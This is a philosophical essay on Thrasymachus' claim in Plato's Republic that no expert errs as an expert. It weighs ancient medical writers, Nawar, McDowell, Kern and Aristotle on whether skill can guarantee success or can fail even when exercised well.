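# Does an expert ever err as an expert? Thrasymachus' argument and trust in specialist judgement

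## What Thrasymachus says and why he says it

The *Republic* is a dialogue about justice that Plato wrote in Athens in the fourth century BCE. Its narrator is Plato's teacher, Socrates, who argues in the first of its ten books with Thrasymachus of Chalcedon, a historical figure who taught public speaking for a living. During the argument, Thrasymachus claims that no expert of any kind ever makes a mistake. A doctor who gives the wrong treatment, he says, is not a doctor when making that mistake. This claim bears on how people rely on specialists every day. If errors never come from skill, a patient only has to make sure that real skill is at work, but if people can use their skill well and still go wrong, trust in an expert has to allow for that. Most readers find the claim absurd at first, since doctors plainly do make mistakes, and many commentators have treated it as a dodge by a man who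 is losing an argument.

The passage is a few pages long, and scholars cite it as 338c–341a, using the page numbers of a sixteenth-century edition. Thrasymachus makes his claim about experts near the end, and he has a particular reason for making it then.

### The ruler's bad law

Thrasymachus begins by defining justice as "the advantage of the stronger", in Paul Shorey's translation of Plato's *Republic* (1930). Socrates pretends to think he means physical strength, and asks whether a diet of beef that suits a champion wrestler is therefore just for everybody else. Thrasymachus, annoyed, explains that he means political strength. He says that whoever governs a city, whether a tyrant, an aristocracy, or the people, makes laws to suit themselves, tells the subjects that keeping these laws is just, and punishes those who break them. In every city, therefore, what people call justice is the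 advantage of those in power.

Socrates then asks a few short questions and gets two further admissions. Thrasymachus agrees that it is just to obey rulers. He also agrees that rulers are fallible: they get some laws right, meaning that the laws benefit them, and they get others wrong. He now holds three things, which Nawar (2018), in *Thrasymachus' Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1*, sets out roughly like this:

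1. An action is just if and only if it is to the advantage of the rulers of the city.
2. Any act of obeying a ruler is just.
3. Rulers can err, and so can command what is to their own disadvantage.

A single bad law shows that the three claims are inconsistent. Suppose a tyrant owns most of the farmland around his city and, to keep the price of his grain high, forbids anyone to unload grain from abroad. The harvest fails, the bread runs out, and a hungry crowd drives him from his palace. A harbour master who turned away a grain ship acted justly by claim 2, because he obeyed the ruler, but did not act justly by claim 1, because he helped to ruin the ruler. The same contradiction follows from any law that harms its maker when obeyed.

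Everson (2020), in *Thrasymachus on Justice, Rulers, and Laws in Republic I*, reconstructs how Thrasymachus reached his definition of justice. He started from the thought that justice is obedience to the law, added that rulers always make laws to their own advantage, and concluded that justice is the rulers' advantage. The grain law is a counterexample to the second premise, so Thrasymachus has both contradicted himself and lost his reason for believing the definition.

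To escape the contradiction, Thrasymachus has to give up or revise one of his claims. Many people today would give up claim 2 first, since they think some laws are too bad to deserve obedience. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, notices that Socrates repeatedly brings up the duty to obey, and suspects that Plato is prompting readers to question it. Nobody in the dialogue questions it, but the dialogue does contain a revision of claim 1 and a revision of claim 3.

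### The repair that Thrasymachus refuses

The first way out of the contradiction comes from Cleitophon, a bystander who takes Thrasymachus' side. He says that by "the advantage of the stronger" Thrasymachus meant whatever the stronger *believes* to be to his advantage. This removes the contradiction. The tyrant believed that the grain law would profit him, so the harbour master, by following it, both obeyed the ruler and did what the ruler believed to be advantageous. He therefore acted justly on both counts. Another listener, Polemarchus, protests that Thrasymachus said no such thing. Socrates brushes the protest aside and asks Thrasymachus whether this is what he meant, and Thrasymachus answers, "Not in the least".

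Scholars have disagreed about whether he should have accepted the suggestion. In *The Doctrine of Thrasymachus in Plato's "Republic"*, Kerferd (1947) contrasts Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator, who called it an evasion without meaning, with H. W. B. Joseph, who thought it was exactly what Thrasymachus ought to have said. Jowett's reason was that what a ruler thinks is in his interest will always be what he thinks is in his interest. Kerferd disagrees with Jowett and holds that the suggestion is at least a real answer to Socrates' objection.

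The amendment would also weaken Thrasymachus' position, which would be reason enough for him to refuse it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* points out, it makes the claim about advantage equivalent to the claim about obedience. "Justice is the advantage of the stronger" then means only "justice is doing as the rulers say", and loses the cynical claim that rulers really do profit from other people's justice.

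Thrasymachus himself gives a different reason. He asks whether Socrates supposes that he would call a man "stronger" while the man is making a mistake. Fissell, in *Thrasymachus and the Order of Pleonexia*, reports Allan Bloom's explanation that Thrasymachus admires a ruler who is selfish with full knowledge, and that someone who merely thinks he is serving himself falls short of that. Julia Annas, whom Nawar quotes, suggests, more practically, that a man with the upper hand who makes mistakes will soon lose it, as the tyrant with the grain law did. These suggestions help explain why Thrasymachus likes the idea of an unerring ruler, but they give no reason to believe in an unerring doctor, and he turns to doctors next.

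### "No craftsman errs"

The Greek word *technē*, translated as "craft", "art" or "skill", means a body of expert knowledge that enables its holder to produce a definite kind of result. Medicine produces health, navigation produces a safe passage, and arithmetic produces correct totals. The Latin word *qua* means "in the capacity of". A doctor who sings badly does not sing badly qua doctor, because singing is not part of what makes her a doctor. Thrasymachus uses a Greek phrase that serves the same purpose, which Shorey translates as "in so far as".

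Thrasymachus starts his argument with two questions. If someone misdiagnoses a patient, do you call him a doctor in respect of that very mistake? If someone gets a sum wrong, do you call him a calculator at the time he gets it wrong, and in respect of the error? Thrasymachus expects the answer no. His idea seems to be that people earn the title "calculator" by getting sums right, so a wrong total does nothing to earn it.

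Thrasymachus grants that people say a doctor, a calculator or a grammarian (a teacher of reading and writing, who might misspell a word) made a mistake, but he puts this down to loose speech. Strictly speaking, he says, none of them ever errs in so far as he is what we call him, so "no craftsman errs". He argues that a person errs when his knowledge fails him, and then he is not a craftsman.

In the last step, Thrasymachus applies this to politics. Ruling is a skill like the others, so the ruler qua ruler makes no mistakes. He enacts what is best for himself, and his subjects must do it. Socrates asks whether Thrasymachus means the ruler in the ordinary sense or in the precise sense, and he chooses the most precise sense.

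In the precise sense, then, a title such as "doctor" or "ruler" belongs only to someone who is at that moment exercising the skill without error. Scholars disagree about whether the person must be exercising the skill at that moment. C. D. C. Reeve, a translator and defender of Thrasymachus, takes him to mean that a person is a ruler only while practising the craft of ruling, which would imply that a sleeping surgeon is not a surgeon. Everson replies that Thrasymachus denies the title to people who are making mistakes but doesn't mention people who are resting.

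Withholding a title in this way is less odd than it sounds. McAleer compares it to a football fan saying that a disappointing player is "no quarterback". The fan knows what position the man plays, but means that he isn't good enough to deserve the name. The fan is judging a player who is bad at the job, though, while Thrasymachus would deny the title even to the best doctor in Athens whenever he was making a wrong diagnosis.

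If "ruler" has its precise sense, claim 3 is now false. The tyrant was not a ruler when he banned foreign grain, so the harbour master did not obey a ruler, claim 2 does not make his act just, and the contradiction disappears. The drawback, as Everson points out, is that a subject must now also judge whether a given law really serves the ruler who made it. At the start of the conversation, he could find out what justice required by finding out which laws the people in power had passed. Some acts of obedience that counted as just a page earlier also no longer do.

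Everson distinguishes Thrasymachus' claim that rulers are a kind of craftsman from his claim that nobody is a craftsman while making an error in his craft. The claim about rulers is easy to doubt. Making good laws takes skill, but a tyrant with an army remains the ruler whether or not he has that skill. If rulers are not craftsmen, Thrasymachus' defence of his definition of justice fails. His claim about craftsmen could still be true, and it is the one that matters for doctors.

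Reeve thinks that Thrasymachus had the precise sense in mind all along, and that his admission that rulers err was loose talk about the same rulers. Everson thinks that he changed the subject without noticing. The evidence favours Everson. Thrasymachus agrees without hesitation that rulers make mistakes, and Socrates has to explain twice why this is awkward before Thrasymachus takes it back. Everson contrasts him with Nicias, a general in Plato's *Laches* who defines courage as a kind of knowledge. Asked about brave animals, Nicias answers at once that an animal without understanding is rash and cannot be brave. If Thrasymachus had always believed that rulers never err, he would have denied just as quickly that they make mistakes.

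Thrasymachus probably claimed that an expert never errs as an expert because he was under pressure and needed the claim, but it may still be true. Everson allows that there is some motivation for each of the two claims, and Nawar argues that the one about craftsmen was a serious position that some Greek medical writers also held.

### Whose idea it is

Thrasymachus introduces the distinction between the loose and the precise sense. Socrates traps him with questions about rulers in the ordinary sense, who make mistakes, and Thrasymachus responds by replacing them with rulers who do not. People often credit the distinction to Socrates because he immediately borrows the precise sense to argue that a doctor in that sense seeks the patient's good and not her own. He also makes similar remarks about wisdom in other dialogues.

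Scholars agree that the unerring ruler is Thrasymachus' idea. For *Justice in Plato's Republic (2025)*, the real dispute is about whose welfare such a ruler promotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it striking that Plato gives the idea to an opponent, since a ruler with expert knowledge, the philosopher-king, later becomes central to Plato's own political theory. Nawar adds that the broader doctrine, that skill or wisdom is enough for success, has been considered Socratic since the Stoics, though it seems to have come from the sophists, the travelling professional teachers who included Thrasymachus.

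McAleer observes that Socrates does not challenge the distinction but uses it against Thrasymachus, who introduced it. The exchange therefore contains no refutation of the claim that experts do not err.

### Three things the claim could mean

"No craftsman errs" is ambiguous, and a good deal of the disagreement about it comes from people who have different claims in mind. There are three candidates:

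- **(a) The exercise reading.** An error is not an exercise of the skill.
- **(b) The possession reading.** The skill is absent while the person is making the error.
- **(c) The perfection reading.** A perfect practitioner makes no errors.

Suppose a surgeon has been removing gallbladders for twenty years. The operation requires her to cut the small duct that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, but today she mistakes the main duct for the small one and cuts that instead. A few minutes later she sees bile where there should be none, realizes what she has done, and competently sets about repairing the damage.

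On the exercise reading, her first incision and the repair were exercises of surgical skill, but the cut through the wrong duct was not, even though she had the skill the whole time. Nawar compares this to trying to jump and tripping instead. My tripping does not manifest my ability to jump, but it does not show that I have lost that ability either. This is a fairly modest claim about the surgeon, and it offers her patient little comfort, as Rousseau saw. Shorey's notes to Plato cite a passage of *Émile* in which Rousseau grants that the faults are the doctor's and that medicine itself is infallible, and then asks for medicine to come without the doctor.

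On the possession reading, which is much stronger, the surgeon had no surgical skill at the moment of the cut. She had it when she opened the patient, lacked it at the duct, and had it again in time for the repair. Nawar states the principle behind this as a conditional: if a person has, at a given time, the ability that makes up a skill, then she would do the thing in question if she tried at that time. The surgeon tried to cut the small duct and failed, so she lacked the ability at that moment. Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain how twenty years of knowledge can leave a person and come back within minutes.

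The perfection reading implies only that the surgeon is not perfect, and nobody supposed she was. It leaves open whether she is skilled and whether she was using her skill when she made the cut. Of the three readings, it is the most open to the objection that the claim is true merely by definition.

The possession reading entails the exercise reading, since nobody can exercise a skill she does not have at the time, but the converse does not hold. A critic who ridicules the idea that a skill vanishes when its owner errs has therefore given no argument against the weaker claim that errors are not exercises of skill.

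Thrasymachus' own words support both readings. He opens by asking whether the man is a doctor "in respect of his mistake", and then says that each expert never errs "in so far as" he is what we call him. These phrases support the exercise reading, because they deny the man his title with regard to the error but leave open that he keeps the skill. The reason Thrasymachus gives next, that a man errs when his knowledge abandons him, supports the possession reading, because a man whose knowledge has abandoned him does not have it.

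Translators have taken that sentence both ways. In Jowett's version of Plato's *Politeia*, experts whose skill fails them "cease to be skilled artists", which fits the possession reading. The version that Everson prints has "in regard to that error he is no craftsman", which fits the exercise reading. The Greek phrase, *en hōi*, can mean either "while" or "in respect of which". Nawar acknowledges the doubt but argues for the possession reading, because Thrasymachus keeps talking about *when* people err and the verb form for "abandoning" most likely describes a loss that is already complete. That seems the better view of this one sentence, but it also means that Thrasymachus said more than he needed to. To escape Socrates' objection, he needed to say only that a law made in error is not an exercise of the skill of ruling, and that only exercises of that skill bind the subject.

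The perfection reading has the least support in the text. Thrasymachus never mentions perfect doctors. He says that *no* craftsman errs, and his examples are people with ordinary job titles who treat the sick, do sums and teach spelling. Shorey's notes, however, describe the craftsman qua craftsman as an ideal, and Nawar reports that commentators tend to call the claim that no craftsman errs false if it is about practitioners and a tautology if it is about perfect ones.

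## The case that real skill never errs

Nawar thinks that commentators have dismissed Thrasymachus too quickly. The possession reading assumes that a person who has a skill will succeed if she tries, and in his view it follows from this that no craftsman errs. Ordinary talk about what people can do gives this assumption some support. If a man says he can lift a piano, then tries and fails, his friends will conclude that he can't. Philosophers sometimes made very similar assumptions in twentieth-century debates about free will and the meaning of "can".

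### The archer who drops her arrow

Nawar imagines a skilled archer called Diana at a competition. She tries to shoot, but she drops the arrow. Perhaps somebody knocked her arm as she was about to let go, or a brief fever came over her, or a sudden quarrel in the audience distracted her. The conclusion is the same in each case:

1. If Diana has the ability to shoot at that moment, then she would shoot if she tried at that moment.
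2. She tried at that moment, and she did not shoot.
3. So she did not have the ability at that moment.

Since the ability is what makes Diana an archer, she was not, strictly speaking, an archer when she dropped the arrow. Even if she won last year's competition and wins next year's, her knowledge had, in Thrasymachus' phrase, abandoned her. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who thinks she was an archer the whole time has to reject the first step.

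The assumption implies that a person who tries and fails lacks the skill, but not that a person who succeeds has it. A beginner can hit the bullseye with her first arrow without being a skilled archer.

### Doctors who needed no luck

Greek doctors had a professional reason to like this view. Some critics held that medicine achieved nothing and that patients who recovered under treatment were just lucky. Nawar points to two medical treatises that argue in reply that medicine does not fail. Both are in the collection attributed to Hippocrates, although nobody knows who wrote most of it.

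*Places in Man*, translated by Paul Potter in *Hippocrates Volume VIII* (1995), says in chapter 46 that medicine is "by now completely discovered", since it teaches the details and the correct measures for each case. It argues that a doctor who understands medicine depends very little on luck and can do good with or without it. It adds that nobody can command luck, even by prayer, but a person who has knowledge can use that knowledge whenever he likes.

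He backs this up with an argument about drugs. A real remedy for a disease will cure it without the help of luck. If it worked only when the patient was lucky, it would be no better than something that is not a remedy, since with enough luck anything will seem to work. This argument leaves out drugs that make recovery more likely without guaranteeing it, which are very common. Suppose that six in ten patients recover with a drug and two in ten recover without it. A patient who takes the drug still needs some luck, but is three times as likely to recover as one who doesn't.

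The claim that medicine was complete looks even worse in the next chapter, where the author blames all the diseases of women on a displaced womb. If the womb protrudes, he tells the doctor to smear it with something foul-smelling, such as a dish of cheese, honey and garlic. A doctor who followed these instructions perfectly would still have failed, because the instructions were wrong. If a defender of the strict view replies that medicine was not yet a real skill, at least for these diseases, it follows that no Greek doctor had the skill of treating them, including the author who claimed medicine was complete.

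The author also knew how easily a doctor can misjudge a case. In chapter 44, he warns that the correct measure is narrow. Food nourishes a patient as long as the body can master it, but beyond that point it makes him thin. Even if medical knowledge were complete, a doctor could still misjudge that point for a particular patient.

The second treatise is *On the Art*, whose author was very likely a sophist. According to Nawar, he denies that anything happens spontaneously, credits no cure to luck, and calls medicine free from error. He therefore has to explain why patients die. He argues that real doctors take on only diseases that medicine can treat. They laugh at people who encourage the treatment of hopeless cases, he says, though doctors in name only admire such people. He also thinks it foolish to call a death from a curable disease the doctor's error, because a doctor's task is to diagnose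 correctly and give the proper orders, and one who does both has succeeded even if the patient dies.

Nawar opens his article with a passage in which Bernard Shaw remarks that doctors claim unerring skill until somebody sues them for malpractice, and then have to struggle against their own earlier claims. *On the Art* had already offered them the defence that their orders were right.

Other Greeks disagreed, including Isocrates, a teacher of rhetoric who considered skills imperfect and vulnerable to luck. It is also unclear how closely the historical Thrasymachus was connected with the doctors. But the treatises show that some educated people held the view Plato gives him, for reasons unrelated to justice or tyrants.

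### Wisdom without good fortune

Socrates also uses this idea in Plato's *Euthydemus*, in a passage that Nawar quotes. Urging his listeners to pursue wisdom, he claims that it makes people succeed in every case because it never makes a mistake, and that if it did it "would no longer be wisdom". He has just made the same claim about several ordinary skills. He concludes that anyone who has wisdom doesn't also need good fortune, though he says he doesn't know quite how he and his listener came to agree on this.

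His hesitation is understandable, because the Greek word for good fortune, *eutuchia*, can mean either success, including earned success, or favourable circumstances outside a person's control. Nawar takes Socrates to be talking about success when he says that wisdom never errs, and about circumstances when he says that the wise need no good fortune. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first, since a ship's captain might make no mistakes and still lose her ship in a storm that no captain could survive.

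Readers have complained that Socrates offers hardly any argument here. Nawar thinks this is because Socrates relies on the same assumption about ability as Thrasymachus. If a person with an ability is guaranteed to succeed when she tries, she will succeed in bad circumstances too.

The idea is more plausible in the *Charmides*, where the speakers are at this point treating temperance as knowledge of what one knows and what one doesn't. Socrates says that people who had it would live free from error, because they would not attempt things they did not understand and would trust their subordinates only with work those subordinates understood. A great deal of error does come from people working outside what they know. A family doctor who hears an odd heart murmur and sends the patient to a cardiologist avoids mistakes in this way. But the cardiologist still has to get it right, and Socrates assumes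 that a person who has the relevant knowledge will do the work correctly.

Nawar leaves open whether Socrates believed any of this or was only using premises his listeners would grant. Either way, Socrates could expect them to find the view attractive.

### Why skill had to exclude luck

The view that real skill never errs was attractive because of a thought about credit. Suppose that Diana and a complete beginner each hit the bullseye. Diana deserves credit and the beginner doesn't, because Diana hit it through skill and the beginner through luck. Now suppose that Diana could have used her skill in full and still missed. Then her skill does not fully explain why she hit the target this time, and whatever else made the difference was luck. Her hit then seems to differ from the beginner's only in how much luck it involved. To rule out luck entirely, one has to say that real skill, when used,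 guarantees success.

This is the best argument for the strict view, and it explains why the medical writers wanted that view. If a doctor admits that her treatment sometimes fails even when she has done everything right, a critic can say that luck decided her successes too. But the argument works only if skill must get all the credit for a success. Someone who says only that Diana's skill made a hit much more likely doesn't need skill to guarantee one.

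### Success as correct procedure

Real doctors lose patients and real archers miss, so anyone who claims that skill guarantees success has to say what counts as success. One answer, found in *On the Art*, is that success consists in doing the right things, not in what happens afterwards. Nawar reports that two modern scholars, Panos Dimas and Daniel Russell, have suggested a similar reading of the *Euthydemus*. On this reading, an expert striker will always hit the ball well, even though he will not always score. Nawar finds the suggestion attractive but notes that they give no textual support for it.

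The claim that real skill never errs is partly right. If a doctor prescribes the correct drug and the patient pours it down the sink, the doctor has made no mistake. The same goes for an archer whose good shot a gust of wind blows off course. In both cases, the person used her skill correctly, and the failure came from something her skill was never supposed to control.

People also make mistakes in the procedure itself. Nawar asks why anyone should suppose that an archer will always make a good shot, even if hitting the target doesn't matter. Diana dropped the arrow before she had made any shot, so there was no good shot for the wind to spoil. The surgeon who cut the main bile duct instead of the small one carried out the wrong operation, rather than the right one with a bad result. Defining success by the procedure instead of the result therefore explains away only the errors that were never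 really the expert's, and not the ones that people worry about.

A defender could retreat further and say that the surgeon's skill lies in her judgement, and that her hands are merely tools. But her error was one of judgement, since she mistook one duct for another. If he keeps retreating, he will reach something that cannot fail, such as trying to do the operation properly, but anybody can try. Even *On the Art* would object, since it says that the people who do not err are those who are able to heal, and that wanting to heal is not enough.

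It is also hard to say what makes a prescription correct. If a correct prescription is one that would cure the patient who followed it, the doctor's success still depends on how the patient would respond, which she can misjudge. If it is whatever the medical knowledge of the day recommends, the cheese and garlic were correct, and a doctor could succeed all her life without helping anyone.

### Skills that come and go

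On the strict view, Diana also loses and regains her skill within minutes, as the surgeon does. Nawar warns against confusing this with a more extreme view that Aristotle, in his *Metaphysics*, attributes to the Megarian philosophers, that a person has an ability only while she is using it. On the Megarian view, Diana stops being an archer whenever she sits down, whereas on Thrasymachus' view, as Nawar reconstructs it, she remains an archer however long she rests, provided that she would succeed if she got up and tried.

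That proviso causes trouble of its own. Suppose that a drunk in the crowd has decided to shove Diana the next time she draws her bow. If she tried to shoot now, she would fail, so she lacks the ability to shoot now, even though she is sitting on a bench, unaware of him. When the guards take him away, she becomes an archer again. Her training, eyesight and arms have not changed, and it is hard to believe that a skill can depend on a stranger's plans.

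Abilities do come and go like this in one harmless sense. A pianist on a train may say that she can't play at the moment, meaning only that there is no piano. Perhaps Diana "can't shoot" in that sense while the drunk is waiting for her. But the pianist is still a pianist, so this sense of "can't" does not support Thrasymachus' claim that the person who errs is *not a craftsman* at the time.

In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates offers a milder formula, on which a person is able if he does what he wishes when he wishes, provided that disease and similar things do not prevent him. Socrates' example is Hippias' ability to write Socrates' name. Nawar revises the conditional to match, so that a person with the ability would succeed if she tried *and nothing prevented her*. The shove and the fever both prevented Diana from shooting, so on this version her failure does not show that she had lost her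 skill.

The quarrel in the audience is harder to classify. The noise may have prevented Diana from shooting, or she may have failed to concentrate, and concentrating is part of archery. To apply the formula, we need to know what counts as prevention before we see how the shot turned out. Otherwise any cause of a miss can count as prevention, and the formula is true whatever happens.

Many errors fall outside even a sensible list of preventing causes. Suppose the surgeon was healthy, rested and undisturbed, but mistook one duct for the other. Nothing prevented her from cutting the right one, so even the milder formula implies that she lacked the ability at that moment.

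The extra clause also weakens the case for the strict view, because Diana's success now depends on nobody knocking her arm, which is a matter of luck. If a defender drops the clause, skill guarantees success, but the archer loses her skill whenever somebody jogs her elbow. If the clause stays, she keeps her skill but needs some luck to use it. This second option is much more plausible, but it gives up Socrates' claim that the wise need no good fortune.

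### A capacity that can fail

The contemporary philosophers John McDowell and Andrea Kern defend a position that keeps part of the strict view without making skills disappear. Both write about knowledge, mainly knowledge gained through perception. McDowell presents his version in his 2011 lecture *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, and In the Space of Reasons' *Short extract from McDowell Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* (2011) reproduces its central pages.

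McDowell argues that although everyone's senses sometimes mislead them, it does not follow that what a person sees never completely settles how things are. He is responding to a common line of thought, which he finds in the philosopher Tyler Burge, that because the senses are fallible, what a person sees gives her at best a good but inconclusive reason for her belief. Fallibility, McDowell says, is a property of capacities, or of the people who have them. To call a capacity fallible is to say that a person can exercise it and not do what it is a capacity to do.

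He compares perception to golf. Even the best golfers miss some eight-foot putts, but they still have a capacity to sink them. When they exercise it without defect, the ball goes into the hole, and their misses on other days don't make that putt less of a success. In the same way, a person may have a fallible capacity to tell whether things are green. She may mistake something for green in bad light, but when the light is good and the capacity works as it should, she sees that the thing is green, and if she sees that it is green, there is no possibility that it isn't.

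McDowell's position is weaker than any claim Thrasymachus needed. Contrary to the possession reading, McDowell's golfer keeps her capacity while she misses. McDowell also counts the miss as a defective exercise of that capacity, whereas on the exercise reading an error is not an exercise of the skill. "Defective" does not imply blame. If the golfer strikes a putt perfectly but it hits a bump and stays out, she has not done what her capacity is a capacity to do. McDowell still holds that a capacity for knowledge yields knowledge, and therefore truth, whenever somebody exercises it without defect.

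McDowell's motive is close to the ancient one. Black (2011) reviews the lecture in *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* and quotes an earlier essay in which McDowell describes the view he rejects. On that view, a person has only appearances to go on, and they can mislead her however careful she is. If things turn out to be as they seem, "the world is doing me a favour". McDowell wants the person who sees something to know it through her own capacity, without needing such a favour.

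Kern makes the connection with luck explicit in her book *Sources of Knowledge*, which appeared in German in 2006 and in English in 2017. Longworth (2018) explains in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity* that she starts from a paradox. Knowledge seems to require grounds that guarantee the truth, because nobody can know something false. But people who rely on their senses make mistakes, so their grounds seem compatible with falsehood. Longworth doubts that mistakes show this. The taste of a wine might settle that it is a Haut-Médoc, but a careless or untrained drinker might use these good enough grounds badly and call it an Aconcagua.

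Kern's solution is that knowledge comes from what she calls a rational capacity, which a person exercises by acting on her understanding of what the capacity requires in the circumstances. Her example is a skier who extends his legs at the right moment because he grasps that this is how to ski that stretch. This brings her close to the Greek idea of *technē*, which is also a matter of understanding. Bakhurst (2018), in *Trouble with Knowledge*, explains that, in Kern's view, exercising the capacity is enough for knowledge when all goes well. He regrets that she calls such an exercise "perfect", since people can succeed without being perfect, and he suggests "adequate" instead.

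Kern's main opponent is Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge as the product of a competence that can fail even in suitable conditions. Hazlett (2017), in *Sources of Knowledge*, a review of Kern's book, quotes her reply that if a competence can fail in suitable conditions, its success in them is a matter of luck. This repeats the argument about Diana. Hazlett answers with the example of expert shooters who hit the target nine times out of ten, even in ideal conditions. He doubts that anyone would say they hit it only by luck. He grants that their hits are lucky in the sense that their skill did not guarantee them, but he sees no reason why knowledge must be free of that kind of luck.

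Hazlett seems to be right about this. Nine hits out of ten are good evidence of skill, and the possibility that the tenth will miss does not make the other nine flukes. Bakhurst's account of Kern suggests she might respond that the shooter's exercise of her skill is enough to explain a hit, while a miss needs some further explanation. But the conditions were ideal, so the explanation may be only a slight tremor that no amount of practice removes. Kern could call the tremor a defect in the exercise of the skill, but she would struggle to identify it as one except by the fact that the shot missed.

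McDowell considers a different objection to his own view. A person can exercise a capacity defectively and, however careful she is, be unable to tell at the time that anything is wrong. So it seems that even when her capacity is working perfectly, she cannot know that it is. For all she knows, the objection goes, this is one of the bad occasions, so she does not know that the thing in front of her is green.

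McDowell replies that this repeats the original mistake. The capacity to know things by seeing them includes the capacity to know that one is seeing them. That capacity is also fallible, but its failures on some occasions do not undermine its successes on others. He quotes Sebastian Rödl, who says that a person who is fooled does not know it, but that this does not mean a person who is not fooled cannot know that she is not. Longworth illustrates the general point with a very drunk man, who may be unable to tell that he isn't sober, although a sober man can tell that he isn't very drunk.

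The example shows that the objector's inference is not valid in general. It could still hold for perception if a person cannot miss anything essential to her own experience, since an illusion that seems just like seeing would then have to be like seeing in every way that matters. Longworth leaves that question open. McDowell does not need to settle it to show that fallibility alone is no reason to deny people knowledge. His reply is less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular judgement, since a person who is wrong may report what she takes herself to see as confidently as a person who is right.

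It is also uncertain how much of this applies to doctors. A radiologist may simply see on an X-ray that a wrist is broken, and McDowell's account fits her well. But a doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever and a blood count is usually inferring it from signs that other illnesses can also produce. She might weigh those signs exactly as a good doctor should and still be wrong.

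## The case that experts err while using their skill well

On the fallibilist view, a doctor who weighs the signs as she should but gets the diagnosis wrong has erred while exercising her skill fully and properly. Some Greeks defended a similar view at a time when others were calling medicine complete. Isocrates complained that the sophists promised their pupils abilities that no skill can give. According to Nawar, Isocrates traced ability to natural talent and practical experience, and denied that there are universal truths of the kind a perfect skill would need. A joke that wins over one jury may annoy the next, and a speaker has no rule for working out in advance which jury he has.

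*On Ancient Medicine*, another treatise in the Hippocratic collection, takes the same view of diet. A doctor has to find the amount of food that suits a particular patient, and both too much and too little do harm. Chapter 9, which Hébrard (2019) discusses at length in *L'usage de la conjecture technique chez Galien de Pergame*, praises the doctor who makes only small mistakes, because perfect precision is very rare. It compares bad doctors to bad helmsmen, whose mistakes go unnoticed in calm weather but are obvious to everyone on board in a gale. Most patients have mild illnesses, so most bad doctors get away with their mistakes too. On this account every doctor errs, and a good doctor is one who makes only small errors in hard cases.

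Thrasymachus could accept nearly all of this. Hébrard cites a modern commentator, Mark Schiefsky, who notes that the small mistakes in the treatise are excusable but still come from imperfect knowledge. A doctor who knew his patient's constitution perfectly would presumably get the amount exactly right. When he gets it slightly wrong, he lacks some of the knowledge he needs, which is how Thrasymachus explained error. But this defence implies that nobody who has ever treated a patient was strictly a doctor for long.

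### Aristotle's doctor

In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle mentions a grammarian who writes something incorrectly and a doctor who pours out the wrong dose. Thrasymachus had used the same two professions to argue that craftsmen never err. Aristotle is explaining how nature can work towards ends and still produce deformed animals, and he takes it for granted that skilled work also contains mistakes. But a wrong dose may be a lapse caused by haste or poor light. The passage shows that Aristotle was willing to say that doctors err, but it leaves open whether a doctor can err while using his skill as well as possible.

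Aristotle comes closer to saying so in the *Topics*, his handbook on argument. In the third chapter he says that an orator will not persuade every audience and a doctor will not heal every patient, but that they have an adequate command of their knowledge if they leave out none of the available means. The opening chapter of his *Rhetoric* adds that medicine's task is to bring a patient as far towards health as possible, and that a doctor can give good treatment to someone who will never be well. This resembles the claim in *On the Art* that a doctor who gives the right orders has succeeded. Aristotle, however, keeps health as the aim of medicine, so his doctor can fail to achieve it without lacking skill.

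Aristotle's reason is that medicine deals with what happens "for the most part". His example, in a passage of the *Metaphysics* that Hébrard quotes, is honey-water, which usually helps people with a fever. If it always or usually fails at the new moon, doctors can learn that regularity as part of medicine. The remaining exceptions follow no regularity, so there is nothing to learn or teach about them. Even a doctor who knows everything there is to know about honey-water will sometimes give it to a patient it doesn't help. Aristotle nevertheless counts skill as a kind of understanding. The philosopher Ursula Coope notes that he describes craft as productive understanding and gives medicine as an example.

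A treatment can fail without anyone having made a mistake, so a case supports the fallibilist view only if the expert's judgement itself was wrong.

### Arts that aim at a target

Greeks broadly agreed that practising an art should bring a definite kind of benefit, as Allen (1989) explains in *Failure and Expertise in the Ancient Conception of an Art*, so failure was embarrassing for doctors. If one shoemaker's shoes fall apart, people conclude that he is a bad shoemaker. But even doctors who met every standard of their profession kept losing patients. Nobody could blame that on one man's incompetence, so critics asked whether medicine was an art at all.

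Defenders of medicine could deny that these were failures, or they could change their idea of an art. Allen argues that persistent failure did change this idea, and that one result was a crude but recognizable notion of probabilistic knowledge. A person with such knowledge knows what usually happens and can act on it correctly, even when something unusual happens.

Greek writers came to call arts of this kind *stochastikai*, or conjectural. *The Uncertainty of Medicine* (Di Piazza, 2016) explains that the word comes from a verb that originally meant to aim at a target. It discusses an introduction to medicine that scholars once attributed to Galen, the most famous doctor of the Roman Empire. The introduction's author says that carpentry, shipbuilding and architecture always reach their goal, while medicine, rhetoric, navigation and archery usually do. If a carpenter fails, he must have broken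 a rule of carpentry, but an archer can miss without breaking any rule of archery, so on this view Diana would keep her title.

Di Piazza thinks that measurement separates carpentry and architecture, which work with numbers, from medicine, which mostly can't. Plato gave Thrasymachus the example of a doctor who never errs, but he later drew a similar line in the *Philebus*, where he put medicine among the imprecise arts that rely on guesswork. This division between the arts seems too sharp, since a beam that a carpenter has measured perfectly may still have a hidden flaw.

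Once doctors admitted that good practice can fail, they had to explain how skill differs from luck, because a skilled doctor may lose a patient while an ignorant one cures somebody by accident. The Stoics, who regarded wisdom as an art of living, compared the wise person to an archer. Like an archer aiming at a target, the wise person does everything in her power to succeed, and she is no less wise if she fails.

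Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle who wrote around 200 CE, did not want to apply this directly to medicine. As Hébrard explains, it would make trying to heal the aim of medicine, and then no number of deaths could count against medicine's claim to be an art. But if the aim is simply health, an ignorant man who cures someone by accident has fully achieved it. Alexander therefore distinguished the function of an art from its end. A doctor's function is to do what medicine requires, and her end is the patient's health. Performing the function secures the end in carpentry, but in medicine it does so only for the most part.

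The distinction between an art's function and its end solves both problems. A doctor who treats a patient properly has performed the function of medicine even if the patient dies and the end is not achieved. A quack who cures someone by luck has achieved the end without performing the function. Results still matter, because medicine would not be an art if proper treatment did not usually achieve the end.

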